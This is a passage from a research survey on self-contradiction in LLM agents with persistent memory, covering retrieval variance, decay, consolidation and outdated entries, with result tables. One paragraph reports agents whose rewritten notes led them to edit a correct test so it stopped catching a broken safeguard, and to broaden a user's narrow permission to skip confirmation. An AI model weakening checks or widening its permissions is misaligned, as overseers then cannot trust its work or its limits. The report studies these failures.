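For TriviaQA, this is (88.5 − 77.8) / (100 − 77.8), or 48%. In the table, overlap is the number of passages that two paraphrases share, divided by the number that either retrieves. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Dataset | Overlap of passages | Agreement, free retrieval | Agreement, fixed documents | Disagreement removed |
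|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 77.8% | 88.5% | 48% |
| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 62.5% | 71.9% | 25% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4% | 65.5% | 76.4% | 32% |
| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% | 42% |
| ELI5 | 27.1% | 62.8% | 74.2% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | 38.9% | 53.2% | 68.2% | 32% |

With an overlap of 27% to 52%, two paraphrases typically shared only two or three of their five passages. Holding the documents constant removed between a quarter and a half of the disagreement. Most of the rest presumably comes from Llama's sensitivity to the wording of the question and from errors by the judge.

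The researchers also divided the Natural Questions set by how much the retrieved passages overlapped, and the results support the conclusion that different passages cause different answers. Where overlap was lowest, agreement was 41.5% with free retrieval and 67.0% with fixed documents. Where overlap was highest, the figures were 64.9% and 69.2%. If the low-overlap questions had been harder to answer consistently, agreement with fixed documents would have been much lower for them too.

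Average accuracy hardly changed. On TriviaQA, 56.0% of answers exactly matched the answer key for the original questions, 55.0% for the paraphrases and 58.7% for the paraphrases with fixed documents. As in the paraphrase experiments without retrieval, many individual answers can change while the average stays stable. On MuSiQue, only about 8% of answers matched the key exactly, so much of the disagreement there was probably between different wrong answers.

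These percentages may not carry over to agents with persistent memory. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, the second model in the experiment, are small models from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording. Wikipedia also often states a fact in several places, so two different sets of passages can support the same answer. An agent's advice on supplier B may exist in only one entry, so failing to retrieve it would do more damage. On the two datasets with long answers, ELI5 and Natural Questions, the judge also counted answers as inconsistent if they only gave different information, so the disagreement rates there include more than contradictions.

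The researchers then trained the models to be more consistent with a method they call Con-RAG. During training, the model generated four answers to each of six paraphrases of a question. Each answer received a reward for sharing words with the answers to the other paraphrases. On the four datasets with short answers, it also received a reward for matching the correct answer.

| Dataset | Agreement, free retrieval, before / after | Agreement, fixed documents, before / after | Exact matches with the answer key, before / after |
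|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8% / 91.3% | 88.5% / 93.0% | 56% / 77% |
| HotpotQA | 62.5% / 73.6% | 71.9% / 88.2% | 37% / 45% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.5% / 77.8% | 76.4% / 95.5% | 28% / 39% |
| MuSiQue | 48.2% / 72.3% | 69.7% / 92.7% | 8% / 23% |

The gains were smaller on the two datasets with long answers, where training rewarded only consistency. Agreement with free retrieval rose from 62.8% to 72.7% on ELI5 and from 53.2% to 59.3% on Natural Questions. Accuracy, as rated by a judge model, rose from 74% to 78% on ELI5 but fell from 61% to 59% on Natural Questions.

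Training seems to have reduced sensitivity to wording more than sensitivity to the retrieved documents. After training on MuSiQue, holding the documents fixed removed 74% of the remaining disagreement, up from 42%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA the share rose from 32% to 80%, though on TriviaQA it fell from 48% to 20%. So on questions that require several facts, a model that handles rewording well may still contradict itself mainly because it receives different documents.

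### Retrieving only part of the story

A search can also return only some of the memories that belong together. An early example comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which simulated a small town with 25 characters, each controlled by a language model with a memory store. The software ranked memories by recency, importance and relevance to the situation.

One character, Isabella, was planning a Valentine's Day party. When the researchers asked another, Tom, about it, he answered, "Uh, I'm actually not sure if there is a Valentine's Day party." He added that he needed to discuss the local election with Isabella at the party, if it was happening. The software had retrieved the memory of their plan to talk at the party, but not the memory of Tom hearing about the party. A third character, Rajiv, had heard that Sam was a candidate but said he hadn't been following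 the election closely.

Tom's answer is incoherent but not a self-contradiction as defined here, because he only expresses doubt. The agents in this simulation usually admitted such gaps in memory. Of 453 answers about whether they knew another character, only 6 were made up. An agent that guesses confidently instead is more likely to contradict its earlier statements.

Partial retrieval is also hard to classify. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) counts a wrong answer as a retrieval failure if the system didn't supply enough information, and as a failure to use memory if at least one relevant entry was in the context. Tom's answer fits both descriptions.

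*SubtleMemory* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how current memory systems handle groups of related memories. The benchmark has 1,522 questions about ten synthetic histories averaging 236 sessions each. Some questions involve similar memories that apply at different times or in different situations. Others involve memories that complement each other. Still others involve memories that conflict without any indication of which is right, and the agent should recognise the conflict.

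The best of eleven systems, which combined Mem0 with an agent called OpenClaw, scored 71.3% with GPT-5.4 writing the answers. GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% when the researchers gave it the relevant sessions directly instead of using a memory system.

To isolate retrieval, Wang and colleagues first selected the questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly both from the original sessions and from the entries the memory system had stored about them. For these questions, the store contained enough information. They then measured how often the answer was still correct when the system had to find the entries itself:

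| System | Similar memories | Complementary memories | Conflicting memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 87.4% | 70.4% | 71.9% |
| Mem0 | 89.1% | 74.2% | 73.6% |
| EverMemOS | 92.2% | 78.8% | 72.0% |
| OpenClaw's own memory | 84.9% | 69.8% | 34.2% |

The first column has the highest figures, though it should have the lowest if similarity were the main difficulty. Wang and colleagues suggest that the questions in that column need only the one entry that fits, while the others often need several. If a system finds each entry with an independent probability of 0.85, it finds both of two particular entries only 72% of the time. Similar entries may still keep each other from being retrieved, but the need to find several entries seems to have mattered more here.

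The low figures for conflicting memories matter most for self-contradiction. Suppose the assistant called supplier B reliable in one session and unreliable in another, and stored both statements. The model can point out the conflict if it receives both. If it receives only one, it will probably repeat it confidently, and a differently worded question next month may retrieve the other.

Chance probably accounts for some of the failures in the table that are attributed to retrieval. In the paper's stage-by-stage figures, Mem0 answered 69% of all questions correctly in the normal condition, but only about 62% correctly in all three conditions. It therefore got about 7% of the questions right in the normal condition but wrong in at least one condition with better evidence, so chance must play some part in the results.

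### When nothing prompts the right search

A similarity search can find only memories that resemble the query, and the memory the model needs may not resemble it. *Keep It InMind* (2026) gives the example of a user who has a cat and asks about lilies, which are toxic to cats. The question doesn't mention pets, so it doesn't match the memory of the cat. Even a search for what might make lilies dangerous for this user returns nothing useful. Searching for whether the user has a cat works, but the model must already have connected lilies with cats to generate that query. An agent that keeps the complete history and searches it repeatedly has the same problem if all its queries start from the same question.

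The project assistant could fail in this way in session 30 if the user uploads three quotes and asks which to accept. The cheapest is from supplier B, but the question doesn't name any supplier. A search based on that question alone would look for memories about quotes and prices. If the model doesn't also search for each company's name, it may recommend supplier B without finding its earlier advice.

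*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes selecting memories by their effect on the answer instead of their similarity to the question. The software has the model answer without a memory, with it, and with an altered version of it. It keeps the memory only if the answer improves and the altered version doesn't do better. On 87 examples, this method had an 81.6% success rate and rejected 99% of harmful memories. But the scoring compared the answers with the correct one, and the software also used labels that marked some memories as harmful, neither of which a real assistant has. The method also chooses only among memories that an ordinary search has already proposed, so it couldn't recover one that the search missed, such as the memory about the cat.

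Another approach is to have a second model watch for moments when a memory is needed. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2026) studied agents that found a requirement early in a task and later violated it, or repeated a command that had already failed. Sometimes the information was still in the context but no longer affected the agent's decisions. The researchers call this "behavioral state decay", although it can happen without anything being lost from memory.

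In one system, a memory agent reads the last eight messages at every step, updates a store of facts and past attempts, and either adds a short reminder to the main agent's context or does nothing. In one airline task, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the records showed a regular membership. Without reminders, the main agent paid compensation based on the customer's claim. With the memory agent, it received a reminder to rely on the verified records.

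With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on 85 command-line tasks and from 55.0% to 61.8% on 278 customer service tasks. When Opus 4.6 was also the main agent, the gains were only 2.4 and 2.5 percentage points.

A comparison of variants on the customer service tasks raises doubts about how much of Sonnet's gain came from memory:

| Set-up with Sonnet 4.5 as the main agent | Success rate |
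|---|---|
| No memory agent | 55.0% |
| All stored entries in the context at every step | 58.6% |
| Mem0 with ordinary retrieval | 60.8% |
| Reminders from Opus 4.6 without a memory store | 60.8% |
| Reminders from Opus 4.6 with a memory store, when needed | 61.2% |
| Reminders from Opus 4.6 with a memory store, at every step | 61.5% |

The last four differ by less than one percentage point, or about two tasks. Wu and colleagues prefer selective reminders because these score highest when the three service areas are weighted equally (64.3%, against 63.5% for constant reminders and 62.1% for Mem0). But reminders without any store worked almost as well on the overall rate, so part of the gain may come from having a stronger model comment on the work. All of the tests also took place within single tasks, so it is still unknown whether such reminders would prevent a contradiction between session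 3 and session 30.

### Whether long contexts make retrieval unnecessary

If the software put the agent's entire history in the context, the right memory would always reach the model. This is realistic for a modest history. The sessions in *SubtleMemory* average about 900 tokens, so 30 of them would take up 27,000 tokens, and a context of a million tokens could hold about 1,100, or three years of daily sessions.

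Models can also distinguish similar items much better when they read them all together. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the 46 descriptions from the small LIMIT test and all 1,000 queries in a single prompt, and it answered every query correctly. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested a model on up to 10,000 facts about drugs, many of them near-duplicates, such as one drug's effect on two different proteins. The model could tell even very similar facts apart as long as they fitted in the context, although the researchers had expected it to confuse them.

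However, those facts were in a tidy format with unique identifiers. In a real history, the assistant mentions the budget in passing, rounds it, and discusses alternatives that the user later drops. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) notes that most long-context tests hide a single target in a long text, so they don't isolate what happens when several related values compete. When the model receives the full history, the old and new launch budgets compete every time.

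A full history also exposes the model to everything else the user has said, which can shift its answers, as *MemTrapBench* and the game experiments showed. More retrieved text can reduce consistency too. In the Con-RAG experiments, increasing the number of passages from 5 to 15 raised the trained model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 59% to 61% but lowered the agreement between its answers from 59.3% to 56.1%.

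For the project assistant in session 30, sending the whole history is probably still better, because it guarantees that the advice on supplier B is in the context however the user phrases the question. Once the history is too long or too expensive to send, a possible compromise is to keep the assistant's conclusions and reasons in a notes file and search only for the details.

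## Decay: memories that are down-weighted, deleted or lost in rewriting

A notes file keeps the assistant's conclusions in every context only while they remain in the file, and a file that has to stay short keeps losing text. Decay is the loss of a stored memory's availability or detail over time. The software may rank old entries lower (down-weighting) or delete them. A language model may also lose part of their content when it rewrites them into shorter or more general notes (consolidation). In each case, the advice against supplier B was properly stored in session 3, but by session 30 it is harder to find, gone or altered.

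### Down-weighting old entries

Park and colleagues' simulated town, described in the previous section, ranks memories by a sum:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model gives when the agent stores the memory. Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of simulated hours since the software last retrieved the memory. The software rescales all three to a 0–1 range before adding them.

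With this factor, recency is 0.89 after a day, 0.43 after a week and 0.03 after 30 days. Suppose session 30 takes place 30 days after session 3, and nobody has mentioned supplier B's deliveries in between. With invented values, and without the rescaling, two entries might compare like this:

| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice against supplier B, 30 days old | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.73 |
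| User enjoyed supplier B's factory, one day old | 0.89 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.89 |

The factory tour outranks the advice, even though the advice is more important and more relevant. Without the recency term, the advice would score 1.7 and the factory tour 1.0.

Because the clock restarts at every retrieval, memories that are retrieved often stay easy to retrieve. The assistant needs the budget every week, so the budget stays near the top. The advice on supplier B settled the matter in session 3, so the assistant doesn't retrieve it again, and it becomes harder to retrieve the longer it goes unused.

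Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, borrowed a forgetting curve from research on human memory:

R = e^(−t/S)

R is how well the system retains an entry, t is the time since it last recalled the entry, and S is the entry's strength. S starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each recall, which also resets t to zero. If t is in days, an entry the system never recalls has a retention of 0.37 after one day and 0.001 after a week. An entry with a strength of 5 still has a retention of 0.25 a week after its last recall.

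These decay curves may work for small talk, but they work poorly for an assistant's own advice. A user who acted on a recommendation a month ago will expect the assistant to stand by it or openly withdraw it, even if the subject has rarely come up since.

### Deleting entries

An agent can still retrieve a down-weighted entry if a question matches it closely enough, but it can't retrieve a deleted one. Any store with a size limit has to delete entries or refuse new ones once it is full. If the project assistant's store has room for 250 entries and gains ten per session, a rule that deletes the oldest first will have removed everything from session 3 by the end of session 28.

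More careful rules are based on how often the agent uses an entry, but they can fail too. Han (2026), in *Retention Consequence in Lifecycle Memory Control*, describes how a premise enters memory, becomes an unstated assumption, and then looks like leftover material to the software that compresses or deletes entries. The advice on supplier B is an example. Everyone is following it after session 3, so the user collects quotes from other companies and stops mentioning supplier B, which makes the entry look useless.

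Han proposes recording confidence and strength separately for each entry. Confidence reflects the evidence that the entry is still valid, and strength reflects how much would go wrong if the system lost it. A small test system called StageMem uses strength to decide which entries to promote, compress or delete. The results support the idea for this failure but don't show that the system forgets well in general.

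Commercial assistants also change stored memories without being asked. Copilot merges related memories, and the older version of Claude's memory updates its summary every 24 hours. Either process can remove details the user never chose to delete.

### Forgetting removes a restraint

Losing the advice doesn't in itself make the assistant say something different. It means that the model has to answer afresh, and the new answer may well agree with the old one. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, separates the two steps. Let m be the chance that the agent finds its earlier statement and follows it, and let D be the chance that two fresh answers disagree, as calculated in the section on sampling. Then:

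contradiction rate = (1 − m) × D

With D = 0.32, the contradiction rate rises from 0.016 when m is 0.95 to 0.16 when m is 0.5, so forgetting makes contradictions ten times as frequent. But if D were 0, the agent could forget everything and never contradict itself. The variation in answers comes from sampling, wording and the rest of the context, and memory restrains it.

This model assumes that D is the same whether or not the agent finds its earlier statement, which is often untrue. In the previous section, the wording that kept the advice out of the context also brought in two favourable notes about supplier B. When this happens, D is highest in the cases where memory fails, so the formula underestimates the rate.

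The model also assumes that the agent can produce a fresh answer at all. It can do so for an opinion on supplier B if the user describes the delivery record again. It can't do so for the launch budget, which it knows only from the store. If the budget is gone, the agent can admit that it doesn't know, which is not a contradiction, or it can guess, in which case it will almost certainly name a different figure. If a is the chance that it admits the gap, the formula becomes:

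contradiction rate = (1 − m) × (1 − a) × D

| Chance m that the agent finds and follows its statement | Opinion, D = 0.32, a = 0 | Forgotten figure, agent always guesses (D = 1, a = 0) | Forgotten figure, agent usually admits the gap (D = 1, a = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

So forgetting a fact can do much more damage than forgetting an opinion, or much less, depending on a.

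*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model first worked on a shopping problem, such as 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each. The prompt falsely claimed that the pens came to $27 in total, so the model gave a total of $55 instead of $46. In a new session, the model received only a short note about the first one. The user then told it that the pens subtotal was wrong and asked it to check again.

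When the note was empty, Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 each declined to give a total in all 96 attempts. Kwon points out that this is nearly inevitable, since the prompt contained nothing to calculate from. In another version, the model had to enter its answer in a number field, as many software tools require. Models usually supplied a number even with an empty note, although Claude Sonnet still declined half the time. None of these numbers matched the total from the first session.

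The chance of an honest "I don't know" therefore depends on the interface as well as the model. The result also supports setting D near 1 for forgotten figures. (In the experiment itself a new total would have been a reply to the user's correction, not a contradiction. But an assistant that has to fill in a budget field in session 30 has no such excuse.)

### Repeated rewriting can ruin good notes

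Decay also includes entries that survive in a changed form. The agent then retrieves and follows an entry, but the entry no longer matches what the agent once said. AgingBench measures this kind of loss too.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested whether consolidation itself causes harm when the original experience is sound. They selected 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without any memory. The model was then given the correct solutions and wrote general lessons from the puzzles, updating the lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same 19 puzzles. When each round instead covered all the puzzles in a single update, accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds.

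Puzzles chosen because a model once solved them tend to look harder on a second attempt, so a separate experiment with repeated runs is better evidence. It used 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 solved at least once in ten runs without memory:

| GPT-5.4's memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one round of consolidation | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
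| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The fall is 20 points instead of 47, but it is still much larger than the spread of about 5 points between runs. After one round, the average had hardly changed, but the model could no longer solve 11 of the puzzles in ten attempts. The lessons seem to have made the model's answers more uniform, including its wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues also let coding agents manage their own memory, with full freedom to inspect, revise and delete it, while they worked through a stream of puzzles:

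| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Memory helped all four models at first, but they then lost much or all of the gain. By the end, only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with memory than without it. Context length doesn't explain the decline, because padding a prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points.

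A further test with GPT-5.4 restricted what the model could do when it updated its lessons:

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

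Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewriting does the most damage of any single step, though their figures suggest that showing the model its old lessons does almost as much. Forbidding rewriting while still allowing deletion gains 20.8 points, and hiding the old lessons from a model that can only add new ones gains 20.0. The model apparently builds on its earlier mistakes when it can read them, even if it can't edit them. No form of consolidation matched the raw records, so some information must already be lost when the model first writes a lesson down.

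These results concern lessons about how to do a task. An assistant's statements about a budget or a supplier are simpler, so summarising them may lose less. The results are still relevant to self-contradiction, because an agent that solved a puzzle and later gets it wrong has changed its answer without new evidence. The raw records were available throughout, so the memory system itself caused the change.

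### Lost doubts, reasons and conditions

The parts of a statement most likely to disappear are the ones that qualify its main point. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave three memory systems ten hedged remarks, such as one user mentioning that a colleague called Alice had been promoted to administrator. Mem0 and LangMem, which both extract facts, turned all ten into flat statements. The third system, which stored each message word for word, turned none of them into flat statements.

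This loss matters because models respond strongly to phrasing. In a related test, five models had to decide whether to grant requests for access to a system from Alice, who was not an administrator. When the prompt stated flatly that she was an administrator, every model wrongly granted 81% of requests. When it stated that she was "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models wrongly granted none, Llama 3.1 70B granted 24%, and GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 72B granted 40%. Adding a source made little difference for most models. The tests are small and artificial, and most of the models are old, but the gap between the phrasings is large.

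Adding a warning to the stored fact works less well than keeping the original hedge. With Mem0, an "unverified" label reduced improper grants from 72% of all requests to between 28% and 52%. An explicit instruction not to trust the memory stopped the improper grants, but the models then referred every decision to someone else, even when the memory was correct.

In the supplier example, the assistant might say in session 3 that it can't yet tell whether supplier B is reliable, because it has seen only one complaint. If consolidation turns this into "supplier B is unreliable", the assistant may repeat that in session 30 as its settled view. The two statements conflict because the first left the question open. If the assistant had only said that supplier B "may be" unreliable, the later statement would be stronger but still compatible.

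Summaries also tend to keep a conclusion and drop the reasons. *Reclaim Evaluation* compared two kinds of short notes about the shopping problem, one that kept only the wrong total and one that kept the prices and quantities. When the user pointed out the error, models with the prices and quantities recovered the right total in 99% to 100% of attempts, while models with only the total never did. Padding the total-only note with neutral text until it was at least as long as the other note didn't help.

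A note with only the wrong total was in one respect worse than an empty note, because it led some models to give a wrong total instead of declining. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 17% of attempts and Grok 4.3 in 57%, though both had always declined with an empty note. Of eight models, the four from OpenAI and Anthropic still declined, but when they had to fill in a number, they repeated the old total in 72% to 100% of cases.

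Losing the reasons prevents the agent from correcting itself, but it doesn't create contradictions here, because repeating an old total is consistent. If the user reports in session 30 that supplier B has replaced its delivery company, an assistant whose note contains only "avoid supplier B" can keep the advice or drop it, but it can't check whether the old objection still applies. Keeping both the conclusion and the reasons had almost no downside in the experiment. When the note contained both, Llama recovered the right total in 95% of attempts, and the two Claude models did so in all of them.

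A memory can also lose the condition under which it holds. In *The Memory Trap*, a judge model compared 599 of the agents' notes about skipping confirmation with what the user had said. It rated 93% as broader than the instruction, by an average of about two levels on a five-level scale. In a related test, users asked the agents to prioritise speed on one task, and only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that task.

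To measure how much of the harm comes from rewriting, the experiment also gave some agents the raw transcript instead of the note. The agents first correctly updated outdated software tests, then met a correct test that had caught a broken safeguard. With its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed this test so that it no longer detected the fault in 82.3% of cases, compared with 0.8% with the transcript and 3.2% with no memory, so rewriting explains nearly all of the harm for this model. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same in 44.7% of cases with the transcript alone, so a complete record does not guarantee that a model will respect its limits.

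Suppose the assistant said in session 3 that supplier B was too slow for the launch but fine for orders without a deadline. If its note keeps only "supplier B is too slow", then in session 30 it will reject supplier B for a business card order that has no deadline. It contradicts its earlier advice even though it follows its memory. The contradiction occurs although m in the formula is high, so the simple model covers deletion much better than rewriting.

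### How a written error survives

Errors can survive consolidation even though each update brings new evidence, because the model also receives the old note and often copies from it. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that keep a running summary and rewrite it after every action. Each new summary depends on the task, the previous summary, the last action and the current observation. If a summary wrongly records that a step is complete, and the next observation doesn't mention that step, the model has no basis for removing the claim.

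Choi and colleagues traced false claims through one run of an agent with persistent memory. Some claims persisted although the agent's observations contradicted them. Others disappeared and later came back, or disappeared without being corrected. A single run can't show how common this is. Their warning that a falling number of errors doesn't prove a memory is getting better applies more widely. If each rewrite drops 5% of all claims, true or false, only 36% of both the errors and the facts remain after 20 rewrites.

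An error can spread even if nothing is rewritten, because the agent reads its own earlier answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, set up a store with ten records of one figure for an invented company. Nine of the ten gave a false value that differed from the true one by one digit. At each step, the software picked eight records at random, asked the model for the figure, and added the answer to the store as a new record. Five models each did this 150 times in three runs.

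Fourteen of the 15 runs fell into two groups. In eight runs, at most 31% of the records were false at the end, and in six, at least 93% were. The remaining run ended at 51%. A larger set of 220 runs split the same way, with just 3.6% ending between 31% and 51%.

The arithmetic of the store explains part of this. If f is the share of false records, n the number of records and γ the chance that the model's next answer is false, then on average:

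change in f per answer ≈ (γ − f) / n

The share of false records grows whenever the model's probability of giving a false answer, γ, is higher than the current share. γ also rises with the number of false records the model reads, so each false answer makes the next one more likely. Chance decided many of the runs early. In 12 of 15 runs, the state after two answers already indicated the outcome.

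The final shares also show how consistent the agents were, although the experiment wasn't designed to measure this. A store that began with nine false records and ended with 11 out of 160 had received only two false answers in 150 questions. Two other runs ended with 159 false records, so all 150 answers were false. In both cases, the agent would rarely have contradicted itself. The run that ended at 51% gave the false value about half the time, so two of its answers picked at random would conflict about half the time. An agent can therefore stop contradicting itself because nearly all the records in its memory have become false.

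The models had no way of knowing the true figure, and nine out of ten records contradicted it, so repeating the majority was reasonable. In a version with real facts, where the models read only false records, they repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. When the store began with one false record in ten, choosing records by embedding search instead of at random lowered the share of runs that ended with a mostly false store by 50 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newer models, ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs.

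Correcting the store early worked better than correcting it late. Without any verified answers, 47% of runs ended mostly false. With a fixed number of verified answers, the share was 40% when they came last, 33% when they were spread evenly, and 20% when they came first. An assistant that confirms the budget with the user in session 3 therefore gains more than one that checks in session 29, when the store already contains many repetitions of the figure.

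### Checking facts before storing them

If errors are hard to remove once stored, the agent could check each fact before storing it. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) propose such a check. A language model receives the new fact and the text it came from, and rates from 0 to 1 how strongly the text supports the fact. The software repeats this five times and stores the fact only if the average rating is at least 0.7.

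Zhang and Li tested the method on sets of facts of which half were false. With Qwen 2.5 32B and short artificial texts, the share of false facts in the store fell from 50% to 1.2%, and the check rejected no correct ones. They call this an upper limit, because the texts were simple and the errors easy to detect. On facts from long conversations the results were much weaker:

| Source of the facts | False facts in the store, without / with the check | False facts rejected | Correct facts rejected |
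|---|---|---|---|
| Short artificial texts | 50% / 1.2% | about 99% | 0% |
| LoCoMo conversations | 50% / 34.1% | about 70% | 42% |
| Multi-Session Chat conversations | 50% / 36.7% | about 46% | 7% |

(The shares of false facts rejected follow from the paper's other figures.)

The check requires explicit support, so it often rejects correct facts when the evidence is implicit or spread over many turns. Losing 42% of correct facts is a serious problem for an agent that should remember what it said. In the simple model, a fact that never enters the store can't be found later. If m was 0.95 and the check rejects 42% of the agent's true statements, m falls to 0.55, and for an opinion with D = 0.32 the contradiction rate rises from 0.016 to 0.14. The check could therefore make the agent less consistent even while making the store more accurate.

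The computing time is a smaller problem. Five ratings took about a third of a second per fact. A single rating was at most one or two percentage points less precise, so a designer could probably use just one and save most of that time.

It is harder to decide what the check should compare a new fact with. In the conversation tests, it looked for supporting evidence in the agent's memory, where the researchers had already put the correct facts. A real store may not contain them. Chen and colleagues tried a cruder check, which admitted an answer only if it agreed with the majority of stored records. Once most records were false, the check admitted the false answer and rejected the true one, and nearly every record in the store ended up false for every model. They don't claim that this applies to more careful checks. But an assistant that compares new facts only with its memory might well reject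 the budget increase in session 12, because the store still lists the budget as 40,000.

Even checking a memory against a source won't catch an error if the source is wrong too. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested A-MemGuard, another consistency check, on a memory shared by several agents. With models from four families, it rejected between 0% and 18% of false claims. In one family it rejected none, because each false claim came with supporting text, but it withheld a third of the true claims.

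### The case for forgetting

Forgetting also has benefits. A store that keeps everything takes more work to search and maintain, and each additional note on a subject can displace another from the context. Forgetting also removes misleading notes, as well as superseded facts, which are the subject of the next section.

Some of the results above favour deletion. In the puzzle experiment by Zhang and colleagues, agents that could add and delete lessons scored 64.0%, while those that could only add scored 50.0%. On a shopping benchmark, removing one bad lesson from a consolidated store raised the success rate. The lesson had led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying something.

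Whether deletion reduces contradictions depends on what it deletes, as the interference example from the previous section shows. Suppose the advice on supplier B competes with 100 similar entries, each with an independent 2% chance of outranking it, and the software retrieves two entries. If the agent follows whatever advice it retrieves, and D is 0.32, three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Chance m that the advice reaches the context | Contradiction rate |
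|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Delete half of all entries at random | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Delete half of the competitors but keep the advice | 0.74 | 0.08 |

Random deletion doesn't reduce contradictions, because it makes other entries less likely to crowd out the advice but may delete the advice itself, and the two effects cancel out. Selective deletion more than halves the contradictions. If the software retrieved ten entries instead of two, the advice would almost always reach the context if nothing were deleted, but random deletion would cut m to about 0.5.

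It is hard to tell clutter from commitments. Age and frequency of use are easy to measure, but rules based on them penalize advice that a user follows without discussing it again. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists learned forgetting as an open problem. Until there is a better rule, a designer can exempt the assistant's conclusions, along with their reasons and conditions, from automatic deletion.

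## Outdated memories that stay in the store

Exempting the assistant's conclusions from deletion preserves the advice on supplier B, but it can also preserve statements that are no longer true. An outdated memory is an entry that was true until a later fact superseded it, and that the software can still retrieve. If the store keeps the old launch budget next to the new one, the assistant can answer 55,000 euros on Monday and 40,000 on Tuesday, even though no entry has been lost.

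### The budget in two kinds of store

An append-only store adds entries and never changes them. An overwriting store replaces an entry when a newer one on the same subject arrives. Suppose that in session 20 the user wonders aloud what a budget of 70,000 euros would allow and then drops the idea, but the software mistakes the remark for a decision:

| After | Append-only store | Overwriting store |
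|---|---|---|
| Session 3 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Session 12 | 40,000 and 55,000 | 55,000 |
| Session 20 | 40,000, 55,000 and 70,000 | 70,000 |

Between sessions 12 and 20, the overwriting store is clearly better because the old figure is gone and can't reach the context. After session 20, it holds only a wrong figure, while the append-only store still contains the right one. The overwriting store also has no record of the original budget.

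For the append-only store after session 12, let p_old be the chance that a search returns only the old figure, p_both the chance that it returns both, and s the chance that the model picks the old figure when it has both. The chance of an outdated answer is:

e = p_old + p_both × s

Two sessions then give different figures with probability 2e(1 − e), by the disagreement formula from the section on sampling. With p_old = 0.1, p_both = 0.8 and s = 0.25, e is 0.3 and the probability of disagreement is 0.42. A perfect search that always returns both figures lowers e only to 0.25 and the probability of disagreement to about 0.38, so better retrieval hardly helps unless s also falls.

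A store that overwrites old entries avoids this unless the software fails to find the old entry, as can happen with Mem0's lookup. If the software misses the old entry for one fact in five, those facts behave as they would in an append-only store, and the average disagreement across all facts is 0.2 × 0.42, or about 0.08.

### Both values in the context

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model uses the current value when the old one is also in its context. They used a history of 455 numbered statements, in which a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one on the same subject. For example, one statement gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one gives Thomas Kyd, so the correct answer is Kyd. Of the 100 questions, 74 were about facts that had changed once and 26 were about facts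 that had never changed.

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. A keyword search ranked the statements, and the software added them to the context until they reached a limit of 64 to 512 tokens.

| Text in the context | Average number of statements | Accuracy, superseded value | Accuracy, no superseded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 4 | 25.7% | 100% |
| 128 tokens | 9 | 20.3% | 96.2% |
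| 256 tokens | 17 | 16.2% | 92.3% |
| 512 tokens | 34 | 12.2% | 88.5% |
| Full history | 455 | 14.9% | 100% |

For all 74 questions, the context contained both the old and the new statement at every setting, so failed retrieval can't explain the errors. Not every error was an outdated answer. The model got 14 questions right with 64 tokens but wrong with 512, and four of those wrong answers were "UNKNOWN".

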